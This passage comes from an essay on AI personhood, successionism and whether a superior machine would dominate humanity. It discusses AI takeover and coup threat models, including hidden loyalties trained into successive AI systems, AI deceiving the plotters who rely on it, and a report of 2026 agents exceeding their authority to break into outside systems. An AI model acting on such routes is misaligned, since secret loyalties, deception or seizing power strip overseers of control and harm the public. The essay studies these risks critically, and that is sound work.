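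Successionists can reasonably reply that racists also preferred their own kind. Slaveholders were loyal to white people, and many would have said they could not help it. Williams thought the cases differed because racists usually felt they had to give a further reason, such as the supposed stupidity of the people they despised, while "it's a human being" is a reason by itself. But stating a prejudice without a further reason doesn't make it fair, so this difference doesn't settle the matter.

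Whether a preference for one's own kind resembles racism depends on what it is used to justify. If a machine could suffer, and someone ignored its pain merely because it was made of silicon, the comparison would be a good one. But Panickssery is refusing to have her own kind removed to make way for better beings, not claiming a right to torment machines. In the history of racism, that was the position of the victims. The Mexica who fought the Spanish also preferred their own people, while Sepúlveda wanted the wiser party to rule. Racism combined partiality with a doctrine that some groups rank above others. Critics of succession keep some of the partiality, and successionists keep a doctrine of rank, though the resemblance is imperfect for them too because Sutton isn't claiming the top rank for himself.

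### Calling some lives less worthy

Most of these replies concern humanity as a whole, but Leo XIV (2026) worries about the weakest people. In paragraphs 112 to 117 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, he argues that treating the human being as something to be surpassed makes it easier to call some lives less worthy. He does accept an authentic "more than human", discussed in the same chapter, which he thinks comes through God's grace.

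Vox finds Leo's kind of humanism insufficient because it locates value in humans as they now exist, and humans have always changed. Farming, for example, changed our diet, which reshaped our jaws. This is a fair objection to the view that no change to the species could be good, but Leo's warning doesn't depend on that view. Talk of surpassing humanity could endanger disabled people even if some enhancements are harmless.

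Like the comparison with the T4 killings, however, the warning needs an extra step. Sutton and Faggella place all humans together below the machines, and from far enough above, the difference between a professor and a patient with dementia might even look trivial. Their ranking puts some people below others only if people also judge one another by the standard that favours machines. Moravec's advice to bow out when we can no longer contribute comes close to this. He meant humanity as a whole and wasn't proposing to kill anyone, but "no longer contributes" was also Hoche's charge against patients in asylums.

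A few people have gone beyond comparing humans with machines and have sorted humans too. The biologist who told Samuel that only a select group would make it through the merger with AI was one of them. The zoologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay about humanity transcending itself, had supported the voluntary sterilisation of people then called mental defectives, and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Yet Huxley had also co-written a book attacking Nazi race theory in 1935, and Bostrom, a leading transhumanist of a later generation, argued for extending dignity to posthumans without taking it from anyone.

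These examples show that the two ideas can go together, but they are too few to show that one leads to the other. A better test of Leo's claim would be to ask successionists and otherwise similar people how they would share scarce medical care between disabled and non-disabled patients. If successionists gave disabled patients less, the next question would be whether they had done so before becoming successionists.

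## Whether giving machines rights or legal personhood takes anything from people

People can want rights for machines without wanting machines to replace anyone. Some critics fear that such rights would still harm people through *dilution*, in which human standing counts for less because the category of person has widened to include machines. The debate is mostly about *legal personhood*, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Companies have it too, so a legal person doesn't necessarily think, feel or matter for its own sake.

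### How dilution might work

In a paper published in October 2025, Leibo and colleagues note that oppressors have justified exploitation and violence by denying some people full personhood. The paper suggests that, conversely, extending personhood to non-humans could make human status count for less. Much of the paper nonetheless defends giving certain AI systems a carefully chosen set of rights and duties.

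Virginia's assembly harmed enslaved people by withholding protections from them, but it doesn't follow that granting protections to machines would harm people. Extending those protections to somebody else would have taken nothing from the people who already had them. People would lose from machine personhood only if something else also happened. Machines might compete with people for something scarce, such as political influence. Lawmakers might weaken what "person" guarantees to suit machines, or adopt a test of personhood that machines pass and some people fail.

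Leibo and colleagues worry most that people could end up only approving their AI assistants' plans, and that biometric checks could reduce people to proofs of identity. Neither worry depends on machines having rights or legal personhood. They add that people might have to authorise so many software agents that they would either lose their free time or approve requests without reading them. Some might end up trusting only people they knew offline, such as old schoolmates, which could leave a small, closed elite as the only people accepted as authentic.

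Both are plausible ways for people to lose standing, but refusing machines legal personhood would not prevent either. The assistant could be its user's property, and identity checks would multiply because institutions were trying to avoid treating machines as people.

A bad test of personhood threatens people more directly. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, examines the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, as chess players do with a chess program. The legal theorists Samir Chopra and Laurence White use this idea to argue that the law could treat software as an agent. But Dennett also said that we may have to abandon the stance towards people he called insane. *Tool or Colleague?* points out that a laptop could then have a stronger claim to personhood than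 a mentally ill person. A legislature that made machines persons because they behave rationally would have adopted a standard dangerously close to the one that denied protection to the victims of T4, the Nazi programme of killing disabled and mentally ill people.

It wouldn't have to adopt that standard. A company becomes a legal person by registering, and this hasn't made human personhood depend on registration. Lawmakers can grant different kinds of person their status on different grounds, as long as they keep those grounds separate.

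People could also lose if institutions judged them by what machines can do. The law professor Ryan Abbott, whom *Tool or Colleague?* quotes, expects that "sometimes people will need to be treated more like AI". He has proposed, for example, that once machines are safer than people at an activity, courts should judge human carelessness by the machine's standard. A driver who braked as fast as any human could might then be legally at fault for an accident that a computer would have avoided. Drivers would lose from this change, though pedestrians might welcome it. Abbott doesn't advocate legal personhood for AI, and his proposal doesn't require it.

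### Bryson's objection

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson made the best-known case against calling machines persons in a 2010 essay titled "Robots Should Be Slaves". She meant that people own and design robots, so people must answer for what robots do. She argued that humanising robots further dehumanises real people and leads to bad decisions about who gets resources and who bears responsibility.

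The evidence for the first of these claims is limited. Kim and McGill found that machines with apparent feelings slightly lowered people's view of strangers, but they didn't test the effect of giving a machine legal status. People might react differently to a warm, talkative program than to a shipping algorithm that a court had declared a legal person so that it could be sued.

The argument about responsibility is stronger. If a machine were a legal person, its owner could blame it for any harm, and the victim would be left to sue a program with no money. Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that kept up the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing banks and brokers hundreds of millions of pounds. The creditors sued the member governments, but in 1989 the House of Lords ruled that the Council was a separate legal person and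 that its members were not liable for its debts. The governments later settled by paying part of what the creditors claimed.

Air Canada has already tried a version of this defence. Its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, and the airline denied liability for the error. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and ordered the airline to pay.

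But making the chatbot a legal person wouldn't by itself have freed Air Canada from liability. Human employees are legal persons, and employers still have to pay for much of the harm their employees do at work. The tin creditors lost because no law made the Council's members liable for its debts. Bryson's worry is therefore a good reason to make owners liable for their machines, which legislators could do whether or not the machines were persons.

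Leibo and colleagues would use personhood mainly where no owner can be found. They imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. Their model is maritime law. When a ship's owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the people it has harmed. They suggest a court could similarly seize an AI system's money or "arrest" its software.

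Maritime law can also leave victims with little compensation. American law let a shipowner who was not personally at fault limit what he paid to what the ship and its earnings were worth after the accident. When the Titanic's owner invoked this rule, that meant some lifeboats and prepaid fares and freight, worth about $92,000 in all. The disaster had killed some 1,500 people, and the claimants eventually settled for $664,000. Suing a thing helps its victims only if the thing is still worth something, so an ownerless AI system would need compulsory insurance or a reserve of money.

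### What governments and the Pope have done

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked for a study of whether the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The purpose was to compensate victims, but *Tool or Colleague?* recounts that hundreds of experts in AI and robotics signed an open letter calling legal personality for robots inappropriate under any model. The signatories argued that robots with the status of natural persons would acquire human rights, such as rights to dignity and pay, while robots with the status of companies would need humans behind them to direct them. Later EU proposals dropped the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament itself declared that AI systems have no legal personality and that their sole task is to serve humanity.

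Some US state legislators have tried to rule out legal personhood for machines before anyone asks a court to recognise it. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. A LessWrong post, *can ai be conscious in ohio*, counts bills in twelve states and lists Tennessee as the fourth to pass one. But The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Tennessee's bill as still pending in June 2026, along with bills in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri.

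Oklahoma's House passed its bill to deny AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The sponsor, Republican Cody Maynard, said AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would" (Straight Arrow News, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). Such bills have support in both parties. In September 2026, Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, was preparing one that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

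These laws are weaker evidence of alarm about machines than they appear to be. According to *can ai be conscious in ohio*, the bills of 2022 to 2024 were largely a reaction to campaigns for the rights of rivers and other natural objects, and many of them share almost identical wording. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article on AI and embryos, notes that Idaho's law also excludes animals and inanimate objects, and that Utah's adds weather and atmospheric gases.

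Supporters of the bills also appeal to the belief that only humans bear the image of God. That belief is a reason to deny machines human dignity, but a poor reason to deny them the legal status of a company, since companies aren't thought to bear God's image either.

In a speech on 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned that giving machines rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility and leaving people who have suffered harm to confront "a faceless entity" (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). He held that machines are tools because they have no body, feel no joy or pain, and don't know love or responsibility from within. He was addressing a meeting at the Vatican that the Pontifical Academy for Life had organised with the Future of Life Institute, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations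 in guiding AI’s development*.

This is Bryson's argument about responsibility, and it doesn't count against a law that also makes owners pay. Leo came closer to the worry about human standing when he discussed decisions that people should never delegate. He said that someone whose name goes on a target list or into a border-control database may be reduced to a piece of data. As with the identity checks, this could happen even if the law firmly classed the software as a tool.

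### What happened when companies became persons

Companies are the closest precedent for machines with rights, because lawmakers have been giving companies rights for centuries. If counting more kinds of things as persons weakens the protection people get, the United States should be a good example. The Fourteenth Amendment of 1868 promised every person the equal protection of the laws, chiefly for the sake of people freed from slavery. From 1886 the Supreme Court accepted that corporations were persons under the amendment, and in 1896 it upheld racial segregation. Adam Winkler reports in *We the Corporations* (2018) that between 1868 and 1912 the Court decided 312 Fourteenth Amendment cases about the rights of corporations and only 28 about the rights of African Americans.

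Black Americans had already lost much of the Fourteenth Amendment's protection by the time corporations gained it, so dilution doesn't explain that loss. The Supreme Court began to narrow the amendment in 1873. In 1876 it threw out the convictions of white men who had taken part in a massacre of black people in Louisiana, and in 1883 it struck down a ban on racial discrimination in inns, trains and theatres. The judges who favoured railways would probably have been just as indifferent to freed slaves if no railway had ever sued. Corporations may still have taken up the Court's time and attention, which is the kind of harm Bryson has in mind, but that is a much smaller harm than causing segregation.

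A company's rights conflicted more clearly with people's in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014). Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops with more than 13,000 employees, belonged to a Christian family who objected to four of the contraceptives that federal rules required its health insurance to cover. A 1993 law protected a "person's" exercise of religion. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that "person" included a closely held company, and that Hobby Lobby could refuse to cover the four contraceptives. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected that the burden would fall on employees who didn't share the owners' faith. The majority answered that the government could arrange for insurers to pay for the contraceptives instead, so women wouldn't have to lose anything. The government did this, but didn't issue its final rules until a year later.

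The employees lost their coverage because the company had gained an exemption from a duty owed to them. Hobby Lobby could already sign contracts and own shops as a legal person, and neither power had deprived the employees of coverage. But its status as a "person" helped it get the exemption. Under federal law, the word "person" in a statute normally includes corporations, so Congress could give companies a religious right without discussing whether they should have one. If machines became persons in general, they too might acquire rights that no legislator had intended for them.

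Corporate personhood has also helped people obtain redress. David Chandler worked for a subsidiary of the asbestos company Cape between 1959 and 1962, and learned in 2007 that he had asbestosis. By then the subsidiary no longer existed, and it had left no insurance that covered his illness. In *Chandler v Cape* (2012), the English Court of Appeal held that the parent company had owed him a duty of care, because it knew about the dust and had taken some responsibility for safety at the site. Suing the individual managers of 1960 would have been nearly hopeless, but the parent company still existed half a century later. The case also shows a danger of corporate personhood, because the subsidiary was a separate legal person and Chandler would have received nothing if the court had not held the parent responsible too.

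People can also gain when a natural object becomes a legal person. In 2017, after more than a century of struggle by the local Māori, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person and recognised it as their ancestor. The law gave them a greater say in the care of the river, after the state had long overridden their relationship to it. Leibo and colleagues emphasise that the law doesn't claim the river is conscious.

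Any loss to people therefore comes mainly from particular rights, and from gaps in the liability of whoever stands behind the new person. The label matters because it can bring in rights that nobody has examined. Leibo and colleagues propose to avoid this by unbundling personhood, so that a machine could, for example, be open to punishment without having a vote. The likely effects on people differ a great deal from one power to another:

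| What a machine receives | How people could gain | How people could lose |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to answer lawsuits | Victims have someone to sue when no owner exists | Owners may hide behind a machine with no money |
| Property | It can pay damages | It may gather wealth and the power that comes with it |
| Political speech and spending | Very little | Citizens have less influence |
| Votes | Very little, unless machines have interests of their own | Copies could outnumber citizens |
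| Protection from cruelty or deletion | People may avoid becoming callous | Owners may find it harder to switch off a harmful system |

### If the machines had a claim of their own

Rights for a river or a company can be judged by what they would take from people, but if a machine could suffer or make plans for its life, its own interests would count as well. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, there must be some relevant difference between them. An artificial being could exist that had no such difference from us, and it would then deserve a similar degree of consideration. Their argument doesn't imply that any existing system is such a being. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to find a relevant difference that every possible machine must have, and being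 made of silicon or built in a factory doesn't seem to be one.

Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that people who create a machine with a mind like a human's would owe it more than they owe a stranger, because they are responsible for its existence and for much of its character. They imagine an owner who has built such a robot and decides to stop paying $10 a month to maintain it, because he would rather have a magazine subscription. When the robot protests, he calls it ungrateful, since it would never have lived without him. Most of us would find this monstrous, just as we would if a father said it to his child.

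Engineers might try to avoid the conflict by designing machines that enjoy serving us. The philosopher Steve Petersen defends this, arguing that a robot that truly wants to do the laundry is no more wronged by its desires than we are by those our genes and upbringing gave us. Adam Bales, in *Against Willing Servitude* (2025), argues that if the machines had moral status, designing them as willing servants would violate their autonomy. Petersen has a point, since nobody chooses their first desires. But parents don't usually shape a child's desires to make the child useful to them, and most people would object to parents who did, however happy the child was. Aristotle claimed that some people were natural slaves, who were better off with a master. His theory was false of the people it helped to enslave, partly because no natural slaves existed. Engineers could create beings who fit his description,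 but if Bales is right, they would still wrong them.

Unbundling also has a precedent in American slavery. In *Federalist* No. 54 (1788), James Madison explained that American laws treated slaves as persons in some respects and as property in others. Their owners could sell them, yet courts could punish them for crimes. A machine that could be punished but had no rights would be in much the same position. This would be a harmless way to organise compensation if the machine were an unfeeling program, but for a being like the one Schwitzgebel and Garza describe, it would repeat the way the law treated slaves.

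Supporters of AI rights often appeal to that pattern. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, Lawrence Solum worried in an early legal article on AI personhood that denying it was akin to slaveholders denying rights to people because they weren't white, though he eventually rejected the comparison. The resemblance is a reason to check our motives, since we profit from machines as slaveholders did from slaves, but it isn't evidence that any machine has feelings. Anyone could see that enslaved people suffered, whereas chatbots learned to write from human text and can describe pain movingly whether or not they feel any.

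That uncertainty is also a reason for legislators not to settle the question by statute. A bill in Ohio would declare AI systems "nonsentient", according to Pluribus News' *States want to clarify*, while Anthropic describes the moral status of its own model as deeply uncertain. A later legislature could repeal such a law, so The Regulatory Review goes too far when it objects that these laws close the question permanently. But until it was repealed, the declaration would stand whatever researchers discovered, and the people who profit from the machines would have a strong reason to defend it. A law that withheld legal personhood for now would not commit the state to a view on what machines feel.

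If machines with a real claim to equality existed, people would lose something by recognising that claim. Men's share of the vote fell by about half when women gained the vote, but this didn't wrong any man or make him worth less. Machines that can be copied would need voting limits like those Shulman and Bostrom suggest, but that is no reason to ignore their interests.

Schwitzgebel and Garza would prefer not to face this choice while so much is uncertain. They recommend that developers avoid building systems whose moral status is unclear, and design the rest so that people's emotional reactions match what the systems deserve, with a mere tool looking and sounding like a tool. Companies have little commercial reason to follow this advice because developers choose how human-like a system seems and have many incentives to make it seem more so, as Leibo and colleagues point out.

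## Whether an artificial superior is more dangerous than a human one

A machine could have a strong claim on our consideration without having any power over us. The philosopher Robert Sparrow doubts that kindness would help us much if a machine did have power. His 2023 article starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that computers might one day take control and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Many people who fear superintelligence (AI far cleverer than any human) look for ways to make it friendly. Sparrow replies that a friendly superintelligence would still be our master, just as a kind owner is still a dog's master.

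### Sparrow's argument and Luck's reply

Sparrow takes his idea of freedom from Philip Pettit, a defender of republicanism, the tradition in which being free means having no master. On Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary in this sense when the person subject to it has no control over it, even if it is neither random nor cruel. Pettit gives the example of a rider who lets a horse wander where it likes. The rider still dominates the horse because he holds the reins. By contrast, a government need not dominate the people it taxes, provided they can challenge the tax and vote the government out.

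In a published reply to Sparrow, Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument in numbered steps. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. Freedom is worth wanting.
2. Anyone who wants to be free should want to have no master.
3. A friendly superintelligence would be our master.
4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence.

Luck compares building superintelligence to boarding a plane. People accept a small risk of a crash because the flight will probably go well. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home whatever the odds of a crash.

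Sparrow mainly argues that friendliness wouldn't stop the machine from dominating us. A friendly machine may never want to harm us, but that gives us no control over what it does. He thinks this is true even of a machine that asks people what they want and then does it, like an obedient civil service. Governments listen to citizens partly because citizens can ultimately overthrow them, he argues, while a superintelligence could presumably defeat any attempt to limit its power. He also applies Pettit's eyeball test, which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. He argues that we would fail it because we would always have a reason to keep the machine happy.

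Engineers might instead build a machine that could never want to act against us. Sparrow accepts that this would preserve our freedom if it were possible, but he doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. He also sees a risk in trying, because the machine's idea of our interests would be fixed, while our own idea of them might change.

Luck replies that the same argument applies to God. He uses the conception of the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who describes God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and infers from this that God is perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow him or meet him as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should therefore hope that God doesn't exist. Some people do hope this, such as the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who likened life under God to a celestial North Korea,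 but Luck expects many readers to find the conclusion unwelcome.

Luck responds by denying that we should want complete freedom. He imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten it. If our superintelligence can't act against our interests, we go on to destroy or dominate all sentient life, but if it can, it stops us. He considers the second future better, even though the machine dominates us in it. He concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as we can have under a master who interferes only when it is right to do so. He also gives the example of parents, whose power over their children is hard to remove without also removing the care and intimacy that children need.

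These examples support less than he needs. The story about the aliens shows that somebody should be able to stop us from committing an atrocity, but not that whoever stops us should answer to nobody. A court can try a war criminal even though its judges are subject to the law. Parents' power over a child ends when the child grows up, and until then the state can remove the child if they are cruel. God is good by definition on Swinburne's account, but engineers would have to find out whether their machine was good, and the machine would be cleverer than the people examining it. Luck acknowledges this last problem and says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of master.

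Still, Luck has found a real gap in Sparrow's argument, whose weakest step is the one from wanting freedom to wanting no master at all. Luck says he disputes the claim that we should want to be free, but he agrees that freedom is good and denies only that we should want all of it. It can be right to give up part of something well worth wanting. If an asteroid were about to kill everyone and only a superintelligence could divert it, most people would accept the master. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become a machine's pets. His argument therefore establishes that having such a master would be a grave loss, and that anyone who recommends it must show what we would get in return.

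The claim that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us is easier to defend, but it depends on a prediction about power. If people could reliably contest the machine's decisions and switch it off, the machine would be more like an elected government than a pet owner.

### What the master is made of

Pettit's definition applies equally to human and artificial masters, though he developed it by thinking about husbands, employers and governments. In *Just Freedom* (2014) he discusses Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband dotes on her and lets her do almost anything she likes, but he is still her master because nineteenth-century law gives him the power to forbid it.

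This strengthens the reply from power, which holds that any superior, human or artificial, is dangerous when nobody can check it. Such a superior could be a king who can imprison people at will, a genetically enhanced elite, or a race that has declared itself the master of others. It can also be a company. From the mid-eighteenth century until 1858, the East India Company, a trading firm with shareholders in London, governed much of India with its own army, and the people it governed could not dismiss it. Sparrow himself makes part of the case against singling out machines. He remarks that many women and employees already know what it is like to anticipate the wishes of someone with power over them, and that some organisations funding research on friendly AI have vast power over the people who use their products.

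If the reply is right, preventing machines from resembling or outranking us would exclude one possible tyrant and leave all the others, including whoever owns the machines. It would be better to limit power no matter who holds it.

C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, made a related point in lectures he gave in 1943. He took the aeroplane, the wireless and contraception as examples of what people called humanity's growing power over nature. Anyone who can pay may fly, but those who make, own or sell aeroplanes can refuse to carry passengers. He concluded that this power is one that some people have over others, with nature as the instrument. If scientific planners fulfilled their dreams, he expected "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men".

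Lewis also thought that a generation able to shape its descendants through eugenics and psychology would leave them weaker, even if it left them wonderful machines, because it would have settled in advance how they would use those machines. Luck's well-meaning master faces a similar problem, because somebody would have to decide what the machine counts as a right reason to interfere, and that person or company would then have power over everyone who lived under it. Lewis expected such planners to be guided only by their own impulses, because he thought they would have abandoned traditional morality, which he considered the source of all value. People who reject that theory of value can still accept his point about who would hold the power.

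Pope Leo XIV also worries about the control of AI by a few. *Magnifica Humanitas* discusses this in paragraphs 107 to 110, just before it turns to the idea of surpassing humanity. He evidently fears both the machines' owners and what people think of the machines.

People have often claimed the right to rule others on the grounds that they are more intelligent. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) traces this idea from Plato's philosopher-kings and Aristotle's natural slaves to modern intelligence testing. The idea was far from dominant for most of that time. Christian Europe valued piety above cleverness, and rulers appealed to birth or to God. Cave thinks the idea revived from the seventeenth century partly because Europeans needed to justify conquest and enslavement overseas.

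Measurement then gave it scientific prestige. Francis Galton, who invented the word "eugenics", argued in 1869 that mental ability was hereditary and determined success in life. During the First World War, American psychologists tested 1.75 million army recruits, and in 1923 one of them, Carl Brigham, used the results to rank a "Nordic" race above others. He later admitted his analysis was baseless. By then, according to Cave, it had contributed to racial segregation and to much stricter immigration laws, which kept out many eastern and central European Jews as the Nazis were gaining power.

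Cave suggests that equating intelligence with dominance also encourages people to fear superintelligence, because those who expect the cleverest to rule are quick to imagine a cleverer machine ruling them. He may well be right, but the fear could still be justified, since a machine might gain power whether or not anybody thought it deserved to. His history is more useful as a warning about the machine's owners, who could present their own wishes as the judgement of something wiser than any voter.

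### Two systems that sorted people

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to find childcare benefit applications likely to contain errors or fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the program gave applicants a risk score, which was higher for people without Dutch citizenship. Officials then investigated the applicants with the highest scores without knowing why their scores were high.

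The authority had chosen citizenship as a criterion, and people were also responsible for what followed. Officials read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit if they had failed to pay a small part of their own contribution, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many from immigrant families, often for tens of thousands of euros each. The program was only part of the cause, since human investigators had also treated all the clients of certain childminding agencies as suspects.

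Parents had a legal right to appeal, but the authority withheld documents from them or sent files with most of the text blacked out. In 2017 one of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, wrote a memo warning that it had wronged parents in a large case and should compensate them, but her superiors ignored her. Journalists and a few members of parliament persisted, and in December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned the following month.

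Police in Xinjiang, in north-west China, used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to select people for investigation, combining information from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), a Human Rights Watch report based on an analysis of the police's app, found that the behaviour it treated as suspicious included using too much electricity, avoiding the front door and seldom talking to neighbours. According to a leaked government bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to what the government called education and training centres and detained another 706 as criminal suspects.

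The Chinese authorities decided what counted as suspicious. Most of the people harmed were Uyghurs and members of other Muslim minorities, who could not effectively challenge their detention in court or rely on a free press to take up their case. The government maintains that the camps provided vocational training and helped prevent terrorism.

In both places officials gave a program some authority by letting it influence whom they investigated. Nobody had to think the program was worth more than a person, and officials already had a low opinion of the people who suffered before any program scored them. The aftermath was very different, mainly because the Netherlands had courts, reporters and an elected parliament. They were shamefully slow, but they eventually forced the government to answer for what it had done. This supports the reply from power.

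Both programs did little more than sort people by criteria that officials had chosen or approved, however, so the cases are not a test of a superior machine. Several times in 2026, AI agents exceeded the authority their developers had given them and broke into outside computer systems. The published accounts don't describe any of these agents as claiming to be superior to people, so a machine can evidently do harm without any belief about its own rank.

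### Whether greater ability gives a right to rule

A superintelligence's claim to be superior could be true, at least about its abilities, unlike the claims of regimes that ranked some humans above others. But superior ability wouldn't by itself give the machine a right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing better to being entitled to command the "expert/boss fallacy". A surgeon may know far better than her patient whether he needs an operation, which gives him a good reason to listen to her, but he remains free to refuse.

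Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, offers the most promising way to defend such a right. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that an authority is normally legitimate if people do better at what they have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A superintelligence might pass that test on many subjects, including medicine and the management of the economy. But Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Most people would put marriage and religion in that category, and many would include the choice of who governs them. Those who want to follow an authority also need some way to tell that its advice is better than their own judgement, and a machine's view of what kind of society they should live in would be much harder to check than its weather forecasts.

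A higher moral status wouldn't give an artificial being the right to rule people either. If a being counted for more than a person, we might have to save it first in a fire, but we wouldn't have to obey it. We already give babies special protection, for example, without giving them political power.

Thomas Jefferson denied that Newton's intellect made him anyone's lord, but he also believed in what Cave quotes him as calling "a natural aristocracy" of virtue and talents. The two opinions are compatible because Jefferson wanted citizens to elect such people to office. On that view, ability is a reason to elect someone, but the right to govern comes from being elected. People could give a machine limited powers on the same terms, so long as they could later take them back.

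A real advantage in ability would still make a machine more dangerous, even if it didn't justify oppression. When a human group's superiority is imaginary, the people it oppresses may be able to beat it. French slaveholders in Saint-Domingue treated black people as natural inferiors, but former slaves defeated an army sent by Napoleon (yellow fever killed many of his soldiers) and founded Haiti in 1804. People oppressed by a superintelligence could not count on its superiority being imaginary. To oppress anyone, though, a machine would also need money, weapons, or people willing to act for it.

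### Ruling without people's cooperation

Human rulers have always needed willing helpers. The French writer Étienne de La Boétie observed in the sixteenth century that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own, and gets the rest from his subjects. Even the East India Company, which had no lifespan to run out, depended on Indian soldiers. Much of its Bengal army rebelled in 1857, and although British forces crushed the rebellion, Parliament took India away from the Company the next year. (Indians simply acquired a different master.)

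AI could remove this dependence. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe several ways a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a country. The systems they consider are much more capable than those available when they wrote, and would surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

One danger is that a leader could replace soldiers and officials with machines loyal to him alone. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army hurrying to deploy robots because a rival power is threatening war. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first. In some situations, the robots then carry out illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

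The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might tell the firm's AI systems to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation, which would then pass it on to later ones. Years later, a government could put those systems in charge of its weapons without knowing they were loyal to him. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons or hack into the army's existing ones. A coup need not involve many troops, since some past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stood aside.

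Davidson and colleagues regard people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. In one of their examples, from 1973, President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office. The next official in line carried out the order, but the outcry over the refusals helped to bring Nixon down. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. A loyal machine would have carried out the order in both cases, and it would not have written a memo like Sandra Palmen's. In Washington, the public might not have heard of any disagreement.

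In these scenarios, the superior is a human being and the machines are his subordinates. To that extent, the scenarios confirm the reply from power. But one person can do without everyone else only because the subordinates are machines, so it does matter that they are artificial.

A human ruler who took power with AI might then lose it to the AI. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion thread *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI with a great deal of power and couldn't easily use people to control it, so a system with its own aims could take over very easily. Davidson and colleagues make a similar point about plotters whose AI is deceiving them. Guarding against a human dictator could therefore require many of the same precautions as guarding against a machine one.

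People might lose power without a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve human needs partly because they need people to function. For over a century, around 60 per cent of American national income has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending, much of it out of wages, makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than deliberate influence such as voting and boycotts, and that we overlook it because we have never been without it.

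If machines did most of the work, companies would earn more by using them, and governments would get more of their revenue from taxing those profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. A government could share out the wealth, but people who once supported the state through their taxes would then depend on it for their income, which would give the state power over them. Each decision could be sensible, and no machine would have to seek power. Nor would anyone have to think less of human beings beforehand. In the argument about devaluation, contempt comes first, but here it might come only later, if at all.

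Usefulness may protect people less than this suggests. Virginia's planters depended on slaves' labour, which gave them a reason to keep slaves alive but none to free them. Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs its people to work, so it doesn't show what would happen to people whose work wasn't needed. Governments also spend heavily on pensioners, who produce little. But pensioners vote, and many have working children who vote as well. If machines did all the work, everyone would be in the same position as pensioners, except that no one would have working relatives.

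*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. That is a strong assumption, because workers losing their livelihoods would still have votes for some time and might use them to slow the technology down. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make resistance harder. Neither outcome is certain, and much depends on how quickly people notice that they are losing power.

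### Rulers that need not die

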